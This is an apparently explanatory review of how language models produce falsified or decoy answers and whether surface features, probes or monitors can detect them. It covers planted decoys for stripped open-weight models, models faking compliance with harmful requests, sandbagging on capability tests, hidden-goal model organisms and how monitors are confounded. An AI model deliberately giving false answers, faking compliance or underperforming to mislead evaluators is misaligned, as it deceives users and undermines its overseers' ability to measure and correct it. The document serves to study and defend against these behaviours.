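# Telling falsified language-model answers from genuine ones by surface features and verified labels

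## What is a falsified or decoy answer, and who needs to recognise one?

A falsified answer is one that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets wrong on purpose although it can give the right one. Suppose someone asks how high Mount Everest is. A genuine answer might be "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high, measured from sea level to the snow on its summit." The falsified answer might be the same sentence with 8,489 in place of 8,849. Because the two match in length, wording and apparent certainty, a reader who doesn't know the mountain's height can only guess which is genuine without checking a source such as an atlas.

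Researchers have trained models to produce such answers as decoys, which are falsified answers meant to pass for genuine ones, so that people who steal or misuse a model cannot rely on its output. Some models also produce them without anyone planning it. In both cases, it matters whether falsified answers differ from genuine ones in ways a reader or program could notice without checking the facts, such as length, word choice or expressed confidence. The Everest example is an extreme case because only one number is false. Many answers are several paragraphs long, and a model that changes one detail may also write the rest differently.

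### Falsified answers and honest errors

A model can also write 8,489 because it has the height wrong. This is an honest error, meaning a wrong answer that the model was neither aiming nor trained to give. Hallucinations, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, are also honest errors. An honest error and a falsified answer can have identical wording. They differ in whether the model could have given the right answer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

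*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested two "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them had it, so the same denial was a lie only when that model gave it. A detector that used the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) separated the two almost perfectly, which no detector using only the visible answers could have done.

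Calling an answer falsified therefore requires evidence from outside the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and they accept three kinds of evidence about belief. The model may contradict a fact already in the conversation, such as a figure that a tool has just returned. It may give the correct answer once the researchers remove the pressure or incentive that pushed it towards the false one. Or it may have learned to predict a body of training text well, which it could only do by absorbing the fact.

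The easiest of these for Everest is to ask again without the pressure. Cooney, Africa and Irving built a test for lie detectors this way at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026). They kept only the trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then had it answer them again under instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying.

A model that can give the right answer may not believe that its false answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower set of examples) to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, it may now believe the sky is green, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false. When they surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms, they found only limited evidence that the models held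 the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. This matters little to a reader who just wants the height of a mountain, but it matters for a detector that searches a model's activations for signs of lying, because a reflex may leave none. Whether or not the model believes its decoy answer is wrong, the answer counts as falsified as long as the same model can also produce the right one.

### Who is looking, and who gains from hiding

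The problem comes up with decoys that a developer plants as a defence, strategically dishonest answers to harmful requests, and sandbagging on tests of ability.

**Decoys as a defence.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and alter them. Some people do this to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) accepts that this will happen and tries to make the altered model's hazardous answers unreliable. It describes models trained to behave normally as released but, once someone has removed the refusals, to answer hazardous questions fluently with a critical detail wrong. The developer wants the falsehoods to stay hidden, while the person who altered the model wants to find them, because acting on a wrong detail wastes time and money. The defence requires only that a large share of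 these answers be wrong and that nothing mark which ones.

The person in this setting does not care whether an error is deliberate, because an honest error spoils the plan just as thoroughly. Russinovich's measurements do not separate deliberate errors from honest ones either. An AI judge marked answers as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written. In the seven of eight models that met his targets, 51–90% of answers had such a flaw, compared with 2–45% for the same models altered in the same way but without the decoy training. For one of the seven, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 73% with decoy training and 45% without, so honest errors may make up a good part of its apparent decoys. Anyone who downloads an altered copy without knowing its history also has a stake, because they may run into confident falsehoods. Russinovich therefore counts disclosure and a record of where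 a model came from among the requirements for deploying the method.

Strategic dishonesty is when a model answers a harmful request with content that looks compliant but is deliberately wrong or useless. Some models do this without any decoy training. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a harmless answer. Many models chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, almost never did. The researchers found no apparent cause for the difference. The explicit choice also let them tell deliberately useless answers from incompetent ones.

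Safety evaluators need to recognise these answers because they measure how often a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) succeeds, and counting a fake as a success makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Malicious users would also like to recognise the fakes, to avoid relying on false answers. The developer benefits when the fakes fool malicious users but is harmed if they also fool its own tests.

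**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test of its abilities. Developers and outside auditors want to detect it because they use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, list several ways it could arise. A bad actor might train a model to evade the tests, or a future model might hide its abilities for strategic reasons. It might also happen by accident, when a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous capability only stops the model from showing it.

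Panfilov and colleagues distinguish strategic dishonesty from sandbagging by the falsehood's intended target. Sandbagging is meant to mislead the evaluator who decides whether to deploy the model, while strategic dishonesty is meant to mislead a malicious user and misleads the evaluator as a side effect.

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging usually has an answer key and so knows which answers are wrong, but the key doesn't show whether the model could have done better. Taylor and colleagues address this in their experiments by training some models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They required the password to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, without giving any hint about how to solve the task. A model that improves that much on seeing a meaningless string already had the ability. Evaluators outside the laboratory don't have such a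 password.

So "detecting a falsified answer" covers two jobs. The person with the altered model needs to know whether an answer is right, while the evaluator with the answer key already knows that and needs to know why a wrong answer is wrong. A method that does one job well may be useless for the other.

### Measuring a weak difference

A surface feature is any property of an answer that one can measure without checking whether the answer is true. Examples are length, wording, format, stated confidence and, where the provider shows them, the probabilities the model gave to its words. A tell is a surface feature that appears more often in falsified answers than in genuine ones. A tell need not be reliable. If falsified answers were ten words longer on average, length would be a tell, even though many genuine answers would also be long.

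Researchers usually report the strength of a detector as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Russinovich trained text classifiers on 6,272 answers, labelled by whether the judge had found a fatal flaw, and the best of them reached 0.557, with a 95% interval from 0.520 to 0.593.

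Detectors with the same AUROC can differ in how useful they are for finding genuine answers. An AUROC of 0.557 could come from a faint difference spread over all the answers, or from an unmistakable phrase that occurs in 11.4% of the falsified answers and nowhere else, with the remaining answers impossible to tell apart (0.114 + 0.886 × 0.5 = 0.557). It could also come from such a phrase in 11.4% of the *genuine* answers. A phrase found only in falsified answers lets someone looking for genuine ones discard about one decoy in nine, while a phrase found only in genuine answers lets them collect a set that is entirely correct, if they can learn what the phrase indicates.

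AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, which is how common falsified answers are. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are falsified, depends heavily on it. For example, a detector that flagged 60% of falsified answers and 50% of genuine ones would have an AUROC of 0.55. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers at two base rates.

| | 90% falsified | 1% falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified answers flagged | 540 of 900 | 6 of 10 |
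| Genuine answers flagged | 50 of 100 | 495 of 990 |
| Precision | 91.5% | 1.2% |
| Genuine share of the unflagged answers | 12.2% | 99.2% |

The detector's 91.5% is only 1.5 points above the 90% that flagging every answer would have scored. The last row is the most relevant to someone who wants usable answers. It shows that at a base rate of 90%, filtering with this detector raises the share of genuine answers from 10% to 12.2%. That base rate is plausible, since Russinovich measured about the same rate on his most strongly defended model. An evaluator screening a model that rarely falsifies answers is closer to the right-hand column, where nearly every flag is a false alarm.

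An oracle is a reliable source for checking whether an answer, or part of it, is correct. The atlas is an oracle for the height of Everest. An oracle can be an expert, an experiment or an answer key, and some oracles also supply the right answer. Someone who has an oracle for some answers can also label them, train a detector on the labels, and apply the detector to answers the oracle hasn't checked. Russinovich's classifier with the AUROC of 0.557 was trained on labels this way, so he treats it as a stronger opponent than the one his defence is meant to stop.

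### What the observer has access to

The user of an ordinary chatbot sees text, and can measure its length and wording, compare several answers to the same question, or ask another model for an opinion on the answer. Some systems also produce a chain of thought, a written record of reasoning that comes before the answer and can reveal more than the answer does. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their detectors with monitors that do not see the chain of thought, because they expect that the reasoning of future models may stop being reliable.

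Token probabilities give the observer more information. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An observer with these numbers can see how strongly the model favoured 8,489 over the alternatives. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. One used token probabilities, one read the chain of thought, and two were probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Probes require access to the model itself, which the developer has, as does anyone who has downloaded the weights. The attacker in Russinovich's setting therefore has the text, probabilities and activations.

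Having verified labels is separate from having access to a model's internals. A chatbot user with an atlas can check an answer about Everest's height without seeing any activations, while someone with all the model's weights may not know the correct height. Training a probe to detect falsehoods requires both access and reliable labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues drew the training material for their probes from a collection of 163,016 transcripts, each labelled for whether it contained a knowing falsehood. Once trained, a probe can run without verified labels.

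### Decoy documents and honeywords

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues built a system that fills a file store with fake documents such as tax forms and receipts. The fakes contain bogus login details and hidden beacons, so opening or using one sets off an alert. To define believability, the researchers imagined an experiment in which an adversary receives one decoy and one authentic document and must pick the authentic one from their contents alone. The adversary succeeds exactly half the time against a "perfect decoy".

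This is the pairwise comparison behind AUROC, and the defender succeeds when the value is 1/2. The restriction to what is in the documents matters just as much. Bowen and colleagues rank attackers by sophistication. The weakest can only look at the documents, but those at the next level can check a name against an outside directory, which serves as an oracle. A decoy that is perfect on the page may fail that check. Bowen and colleagues also concede that a perfect decoy might be unachievable in practice.

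Some decoys work without raising an alarm. Scientific American's *AI Creates False Documents That Fake Out Hackers* described WE-FORGE, a Dartmouth College system that generates fake versions of patents under development by replacing key terms with related ones. A thief looking for a drug formula would have to check each version in detail and might invest in a few of the fakes. Graduate students in computer science and chemistry found the fakes highly believable, which is a weaker result than finding them indistinguishable from real documents. Because the protection comes from the effort of checking, WE-FORGE is closer to language-model decoys than a document with a beacon is.

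The honeyword is the cleanest mathematical version of a decoy answer. Thieves often steal a website's file of scrambled passwords and unscramble them by brute force. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) propose that the site store *k* passwords for each user, one real and *k* − 1 fake. The fakes are called honeywords. They recommend *k* = 20, so a thief who unscrambles the file must choose among 20 candidates for each user.

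Juels and Rivest measure the quality of the fakes with a game in which the thief sees the list and either passes or names one entry as the real password. A method of making honeywords is "ε-flat" if the best possible thief, when he names an entry, is right with probability ε. Picking at random from *k* entries succeeds with probability 1/*k*, so ε can't be lower than that. Perfect flatness is ε = 1/*k*, which is 5% for 20 entries. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) uses the term differently, for a scale from 0 to 1 on which 1 is best. When *k* = 2, ε is nearly the same measure as AUROC. A thief with one real and one fake entry, using a detector with an AUROC of 0.557, would choose correctly 55.7% of the time.

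The site must still be able to recognise the real password. It uses a separate, hardened server called the honeychecker, which stores only the position of the real password in each user's list, not the passwords themselves. When someone logs in with the seventh entry, the main server sends the number seven to the honeychecker, which can raise an alarm if that is not the stored position.

The honeychecker is an oracle in the full sense, and the scheme depends on who can consult it and at what risk. A thief who steals its table of positions no longer has to guess which password is real, so the honeywords offer no protection. A thief without the table can still query it by trying to log in, which *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes as using the server as a "verification oracle". But each wrong guess risks an alarm. If 20 entries all look equally likely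 to be the real password, the thief's first attempt hits a honeyword 95% of the time. Juels and Rivest point out that much poorer fakes could still be useful, since even a 25% chance of catching each attempt would expose anyone who tried to exploit a stolen file on a large scale.

Fake passwords were much easier to detect in practice than in the ideal case. Wang and colleagues tested four of the original methods on 104 million real passwords. With 20 entries per user, a basic attacker found the real password on the first guess 29–33% of the time, rather than the ideal 5%. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised this to 34–49%, and knowing the user's name, birthday and similar details raised it to 57–68%. None of these attackers needed to consult an oracle about the account, because they knew what real passwords tend to look like and randomly altered ones look different.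 The original methods relied on informal arguments that the fakes would pass, which is a reason to distrust similar arguments about language-model decoys until someone has tested the decoys. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024) found further weaknesses when the attacker knows the same user's passwords from other sites. According to Das and Kundu, no major authentication platform had adopted the idea after more than a decade of research.

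Language-model decoys differ from honeywords in ways that help both attackers and defenders. A thief with a password file knows that exactly one entry in each list is real. Someone who samples a model several times has no such guarantee. On Qwen3-14B, the strongest case in Russinovich's study, all four sampled answers were fatally flawed for 54 of 74 test questions. An answer also has many parts, so one that is wrong as a whole may still contain correct pieces, whereas a password is either right or wrong. The defender loses the alarm that honeywords provide, because the new owner of a downloaded model can question it without anyone noticing. Only the effort of checking the answers, or the consequences of acting on a wrong one, can deter that owner.

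## How are decoy answers made, and where could tells come from?

Wrong answers are often easy to spot because they ramble, contradict themselves or recommend something absurd. To make decoys pass for genuine answers, Russinovich prevents these flaws with a written specification. Each decoy must keep the topic, tone, format, length and directness of the genuine answer it replaces, without adding disclaimers or hedges. It should falsify exactly one critical element, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps, and leave everything else unchanged.

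A decoy bread recipe, for example, would list the same ingredients and steps as the genuine one but set the oven to 120°C instead of 220°C. The loaf would come out pale and doughy, and a beginner wouldn't know why.

Russinovich also specifies that all the decoys for a given answer should give the same false value. If someone asked for the recipe fifty times and every decoy gave a different temperature, the correct one might still be the most common, because the occasional genuine answers would agree with each other.

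### Letting the model write its own decoys

Russinovich starts with hazardous requests from publicly available safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and keeps only those that the original model refuses every time. A copy of the model stripped of its safety training answers these requests. An AI judge picks out the answers that are detailed and accurate enough to be worth falsifying, and the stripped copy then writes decoy versions of them.

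If a different model wrote the decoys, the model in training could learn the other model's vocabulary and formatting along with the falsehoods, and that style could become a tell. Decoys written by the model in training stay close to what it would produce anyway.

An automated loop then checks each decoy. If the false element would not make the procedure fail, or if other elements have changed too much, the model tries again. Further checks look for known tells and confirm that the text looks like a working procedure. In the finished collections, 91–100% of decoys passed, depending on the model. A decoy that passes describes a procedure that fails, but the procedure may still be unsafe to attempt. In a review of 1,408 decoys, 8.8% appeared to increase the hazard.

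### Training that takes effect only after stripping

To keep the decoys hidden until someone strips out the safety training, Russinovich simulates the stripping during training and adjusts the model's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

*L* = *L*(decoy) + *L*(refusal) + 2 × *L*(drift)

*L*(decoy) is small when the stripped version of the model gives the decoys a high probability. *L*(refusal) is small when the unstripped version gives a high probability to the original model's refusals. *L*(drift) measures how far the unstripped version has moved from the original on ordinary requests, and it counts double.

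To test whether the simulation ties the behaviour to stripping, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to begin its responses with a harmless marker word instead of giving decoys. With the simulation, the average probability of the marker was 0.55% before stripping and 99.98% after. Without the simulation, it was 78.31% before and 0.14% after. This is strong evidence that the simulation ties a marker word to stripping, but the experiment did not test wrong answers, which are a more complicated behaviour.

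After 300 steps of this training, the stripped model sometimes gives decoys, but it can still answer correctly and often gives usable answers. Russinovich reduces these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely relative to the other. The stripped model answers each training question 16 times, and a judge marks every answer. Each pair has a fatally flawed answer to favour and a usable answer to avoid. Russinovich repeats this for up to eight rounds. When he used DPO without the initial training, only 4.7% of answers had a fatal flaw, close to the rate without any decoy training.

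### How often the answers were wrong

To pass, a model had to give fatally flawed answers at least 40% of the time after stripping, and its normal behaviour could change only within set limits. The seven models that passed gave such answers 27–84 percentage points more often than copies of the same models without decoy training. The table shows the rates on questions that Russinovich kept out of training.

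| Model | Fatally flawed with decoy training | Fatally flawed without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% | 71.3 |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4% | 6.9% | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 6.4% | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 9.8% | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed) | 20.2% | 13.6% | 6.6 |

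These differences are probably too large, because they rely on an AI judge that missed many errors. A subject expert who did not know the judge's verdicts confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws it reported, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers it passed. If the judge made these mistakes equally often with and without decoy training, a measured flaw rate of *p* would correspond to a true rate of 0.857*p* + 0.404(1 − *p*), or 0.404 + 0.453*p*. Every difference in the table would then shrink to about 45% of its size, with the 71.3 points for Qwen3-14B falling to about 32. Russinovich also concludes that the gains are still positive but roughly half as large as the automated figures.

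The trained models also changed more than one element. On the models where Russinovich could measure it, answers gave the correct value for about 12–37% of their critical elements, compared with about 52% without decoy training. Both figures are somewhat low because he compared each answer with a single reference procedure and counted valid alternatives as wrong. Even so, the gap suggests the models learned something broader than the specification. The specification controls the training examples, and the answers a model writes later can differ from those examples in style as well as content.

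### Decoys meant to fool software

Other researchers have designed decoys against automated jailbreak programs, which send a request, use an AI judge to decide whether the reply is harmful, and keep rewording the request until the judge labels a reply harmful. A decoy that the judge wrongly labels harmful can make the program stop, even if no person would believe the decoy.

Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, observe that jailbroken models tend to assign higher probability to more harmful answers than to less harmful ones. To reverse this, they created 5,000 misleading or nonsensical answers to harmful requests, which they call honeypots. They apply the model's existing safeguard training to both the honeypots and the truly harmful answers, so that the model learns to avoid both. They then add a preference loss modelled on DPO, which tilts the model slightly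 towards the honeypots in case the safeguard fails.

One example answer in *Training with Honeypots* explains how to write hate mail to a public figure, and recommends finding invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and posting the letter to the wind. Four AI judges rated this harmful, but a human did not. When the researchers added the preference loss to Qwen3 8B, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, and human annotators found the resulting answers less actionable and often nonsensical. That suits the paper's aim of making a model's failures less useful, but it would be a poor result for Russinovich, whose decoys have to fool a human reader.

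*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAct, a system that produces decoy answers without changing the model's weights. Whenever the model refuses a request, a separate AI agent writes a harmless reply that resembles a successful jailbreak. The agent works from a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce anything dangerous. Another AI evaluates the reply and returns it with criticisms until a version passes as harmful or the attempts run out. Some of the replies that pass consist of emoji or Morse code, which most people would find odd.

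Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models against four automated attack methods. Attack success fell by an average of 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model, and the largest single drop was from 94% to zero. ProAct acts only after a refusal, so an attacker whose request gets past the model's own safeguards receives the genuine answer.

Unlike ProAct, which tries to make the attacker stop early, *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the attacker busy. It gives four AI agents different instructions. One delays the attacker with ambiguous replies, another offers suggestions that seem useful but are too generic to act on, and the other two analyse the conversation and coordinate the defence. In tests on older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, attack success was on average 68.77% lower than with competing defences. An attentive reader could notice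 HoneyTrap's vagueness, which is the opposite of the directness that Russinovich requires.

ProAct and HoneyTrap run alongside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Russinovich's decoys are part of the weights, but jailbreak prompts do not trigger them. When he jailbroke the released Qwen3-14B with prompts alone, 18.6% of its answers had a fatal flaw, about the same as for the original model. A developer worried about both jailbreak prompts and misuse of downloaded weights would need more than one defence.

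### Models that falsify without decoy training

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports an experiment in which models had to choose between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking an answer. The instructions described refusing as giving up helpfulness, complying as giving up harmlessness, and faking as giving up honesty. The researchers supplied balanced arguments and a worked example for each option. Each model then reasoned in a scratchpad, named its choice and wrote the matching response.

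The choices varied widely, even between models from the same company. Grok-3 mini and Grok-4 often faked their answers while Grok-3 was mostly honest, and GLM-4.5 Air faked more often than the larger GLM-4.5. In the Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more often. But across 41 models, the correlation between faking and general capability was only 0.21 and not statistically significant.

Panfilov and colleagues tested three possible explanations. Preference training did not seem to be responsible, since preference-trained models faked no more often than their earlier versions. Turning reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 family made no significant difference either. The models that faked most also did no worse on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model will lie under pressure. These comparisons were small, with only nine models in the MASK one, so they could easily have missed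 a moderate effect.

The experiment also can't show how often a model would fake an answer in ordinary use, because the instructions listed faking as an option, and a model may choose it even if it would never have faked an answer without the suggestion. The researchers acknowledge that different wording could change the results. But every model got the same options, so the instructions alone can't explain why closely related models chose differently.

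### Where tells could come from

All of these methods produce wrong answers by a different process from the one that produces genuine answers, and any difference in the process can leave a trace in the text.

The most obvious difference is that decoys and genuine answers could come from different models with different habits. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to run ProAct's agents while protecting models such as Qwen2.5-7B. In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) add bait questions from a separately trained Llama model to the main model's replies. ProAct's agent also sees only a summary of the user's request, so its reply may overlook details of the original. If a user asked for directions from Leeds station with a heavy suitcase, a reply written from the summary "wants directions" might mention neither Leeds nor the suitcase.

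An instruction to deceive can change more than the facts in an answer. HoneyTrap's agents are vague because they are instructed to be. A model may also write about the deception in its chain of thought. When Panfilov and colleagues told models to give wrong answers to certain maths problems, GPT-5 could read the reasoning and answers and identify the deliberate errors about as well as probes could from the activations. Training can remove this source of tells, since a stripped model with Russinovich's training needs no instruction to deceive. However, its training examples were written for the purpose, and it may have learned some of their patterns.

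Falsifying an answer can also let a model skip the reasoning that a genuine answer needs. Suppose someone asks when a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes will arrive. To answer correctly, a model has to add the two to get 12:15, and it may show its working. A model that only needs a wrong time can write 12:45 without adding anything. The decoy might then be shorter, or contain working that does not lead to its conclusion. Changing one number in a finished answer can also make it contradict other numbers that depend on it. If Everest's height is changed from 8,849 to 8,489 metres but the figure in feet is left at 29,032, the two no longer match.

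A model may also add filler around the false element. It might justify an oven temperature of 120°C at length, when a genuine recipe would just state the temperature. Or it might avoid the critical step and pad the answer with general background. Russinovich's rules on length and directness are meant to keep such filler out of the training examples.

Preference training can create tells of its own, or make rare ones common. For each pair of answers, DPO tries to increase this quantity:

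Δ = log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)]

Here *w* is the flawed answer to favour and *l* is the usable answer to avoid. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives to it. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can increase Δ by making any wording typical of the flawed answers more likely, even if that wording is unrelated to the error.

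Suppose the phrase "for best results" appears in 4% of flawed answers and 1% of usable ones, and training favours the flawed answer in each pair. If the pairs are random, the phrase would appear only in the flawed answer 3.96% of the time (0.04 × 0.99) and only in the usable answer 0.96% of the time (0.01 × 0.96). Training would therefore reinforce the phrase about four times as often as it discouraged it. The next round would start with a model that uses the phrase more, so the effect could grow.

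Russinovich found this kind of amplification in practice. His training examples had passed the checks for known tells, but DPO still increased the share of decoys with recognisable wording. He then excluded flawed answers with such wording from the favoured side of the pairs, which capped these marked decoys at 1.7% of sampled answers. Spotting so few decoys barely helps someone looking for genuine answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers were flawed and 17 of those were marked, discarding those 17 would raise the share of genuine answers from 10% to 10.2%. But the filter only catches wording on a known list, so DPO could still amplify other tells, and the trained model's answers need a separate audit.

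## How can one test whether falsified answers carry a surface signal?

To test for a surface signal, a researcher collects falsified and genuine answers, then trains a detector to tell them apart by their surface features. If the detector does better than guessing, the two groups differ, but it is harder to show that falsification is the reason. For example, if the genuine answers were mostly about cooking and the falsified ones mostly about chemistry, a detector could do very well by looking for the word "oven". A difference other than falsification that a detector can use to separate the groups is called a confound.

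### A detector that recognised the writer

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a study of sandbagging by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, shows how misleading a confound can be. The researchers tested a classifier trained on the embeddings of deceptive and honest texts. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, so that texts with similar content and style get similar lists. Such a classifier seems a natural way to catch a sandbagging model, but the researchers say nobody had tested this approach before.

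The detector's recall, the share of sandbagging it caught, was 89% (95% interval 82% to 94%) in an evaluation that mixed answers from different models. Recall fell to 2% (interval 0% to 8%) when the deceptive and honest answers came from the same model.

The detector had learned which model was writing. If one model often uses numbered lists, another usually writes paragraphs, and most of the deceptive answers come from the first, a detector that only identifies lists will catch most of the deception. Lin and colleagues checked this by testing whether the detectors could tell one model's honest answers from another's. The detectors separated those with high accuracy too.

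When different models write the genuine and falsified answers, the difference in style can sometimes reveal which are falsified. In ProAct, a defence in which a second model writes the decoys, users would see the same difference in style that a detector learned in the test. But this difference is absent when a model writes its own decoys, and a test whose genuine and falsified answers come from different models cannot show whether self-written decoys carry some other signal.

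Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that the developer trusts reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The ratings depended heavily on correctness, and wrong answers tended to be rated more suspicious than correct ones. The correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66, so correctness could account for about 44% of the variation in the ratings (0.66 squared). A monitor like this does well in any test where the falsified answers are all wrong and the genuine ones mostly right, but it would also flag an honest model that was bad at the task.

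In *White Box Control at UK AISI: Update on Sandbagging*, Bloom, Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute told a small model to sandbag on mostly multiple-choice tests and had a second model check its written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. This monitor could solve the easy questions itself, so it identified wrong answers and inferred sandbagging from them. Its performance seemed to get worse as the questions got harder, as one would expect if it relied on solving them. A monitor that can solve the questions is partly checking whether the answers are correct, so its success is not evidence that falsified answers carry a surface signal.

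### Separating the writer, the error and the intent

A rough model shows which comparisons can remove these confounds. Suppose a detector gives every answer a suspicion score. The score rises by *a* if model A wrote the answer rather than model B, by *b* if the answer is wrong, and by *c* if the error is deliberate. The difference between two groups' average scores is then the sum of the terms for whatever differs between them.

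| Comparison | What differs | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified answers from A, genuine correct answers from B | Writer, correctness, intent | *a* + *b* + *c* |
| Falsified and genuine correct answers, both from A | Correctness, intent | *b* + *c* |
| Genuine correct answers from A, genuine correct answers from B | Writer | *a* |
| Falsified answers and honest errors, both from A | Intent | *c* |

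The table lists the three controls that Lin and colleagues recommend. Taking both groups of answers from the same model removes *a*. Comparing honest answers with other honest answers measures *a* alone, which shows how well a detector could score with no falsehood to detect. Comparing deliberate errors with honest errors removes *b* as well, leaving only the effect of intent. Real scores won't add up this neatly, since a model might change its style only when it falsifies answers to hard questions, but the comparisons still isolate the same things.

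Someone with an altered model wants to avoid every wrong answer, so *b* + *c* is the useful quantity for them. An evaluator with an answer key needs *c*.

Comparing two sets of genuine answers is worthwhile even when only one model is involved. The researcher can collect the sets under two different instructions to be truthful and train the detector to tell them apart. If it succeeds, the instructions themselves are changing the surface features of the answers. The comparison should also reveal other differences between the sets, such as a lower length limit or a later software version in one of them.

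Further training also changes how a model writes, even when the training has nothing to do with falsehood, so differences in style between a decoy-trained model and its original may not be signs of falsification. One way to control for this is to compare the decoy-trained model's flawed answers with its own sound ones. Another is to compare the decoy-trained model with a copy of the original trained for just as long on correct answers in the same format.

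Honest errors are the hardest group to collect fairly. A model makes most of them on questions it finds difficult, so if the deliberate errors are all on easy questions, a detector can learn to recognize difficulty instead of intent. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting both kinds of error on questions the model usually, but not always, gets right. If it is right four times in five, about one attempt in five gives an honest error, and the other four show that it can answer correctly. Up to a fifth of the deliberate errors would have been wrong anyway, which makes any real difference between the groups look slightly smaller.

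### Collecting and labelling the answers

The first step is to confirm that the model knows the answers, as Cooney and colleagues did with their neutral prompt. They had already used another model to remove trivia questions whose listed answer was incorrect or not unique, since a mistake in the key can make a genuine answer look false. One correct answer is fairly weak evidence of knowledge when guessing is easy. A model guessing among four options will be right one time in four, but right five times in a row only once in 1,024.

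Next, the same model has to give a genuine and a falsified answer to each question. Cooney and colleagues paired each question with one of 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and one of 64 that encouraged lying, which produced about 5,000 answers. Using many instructions matters because a single one, such as "play a con artist", might give every falsified answer the same style. The honest answers need instructions too, because otherwise the detector could learn to tell whether the model had been given special instructions.

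The detector must not have access to the instructions. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, only the sandbagged answers came with an instruction to sandbag, so the researchers hid it from the monitor, which would otherwise have been right every time. The falsified answers should also be written with some effort to pass as genuine. In a later experiment, the same team did not instruct a larger model to be subtle, and it sometimes submitted "Fake flag" as its solution to a hacking exercise. Catching such an answer does not show that a detector can catch one written to look genuine.

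Labels can also be wrong. Bloom, Taylor and colleagues counted an answer as sandbagged only if the model was right without the instruction and wrong with it. This rule is sensible, but it also counts some chance errors as sandbagging. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time and ignores the instruction will still be right without it and wrong with it 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Asking the question several times without the instruction shows how often this happens.

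*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem on a large scale. The researchers recorded a model's answers under neutral questioning, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the mistakes came from tests of sycophancy, in which the user hints at a preferred answer. A hint sometimes changed the model's answer at random, towards the user's view or away from it, but the original labels counted every change towards it as a lie. The researchers found even their best labels hard to trust.

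Wrong labels usually make a tell look weaker than it is. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers labelled falsified that really are falsified, and *p*₀ the share of answers labelled genuine that are in fact falsified. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the wording of the answers, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With perfect labels, *p*₁ − *p*₀ is 1 and the measured signal keeps its full size. If a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the measured signal is half as large.

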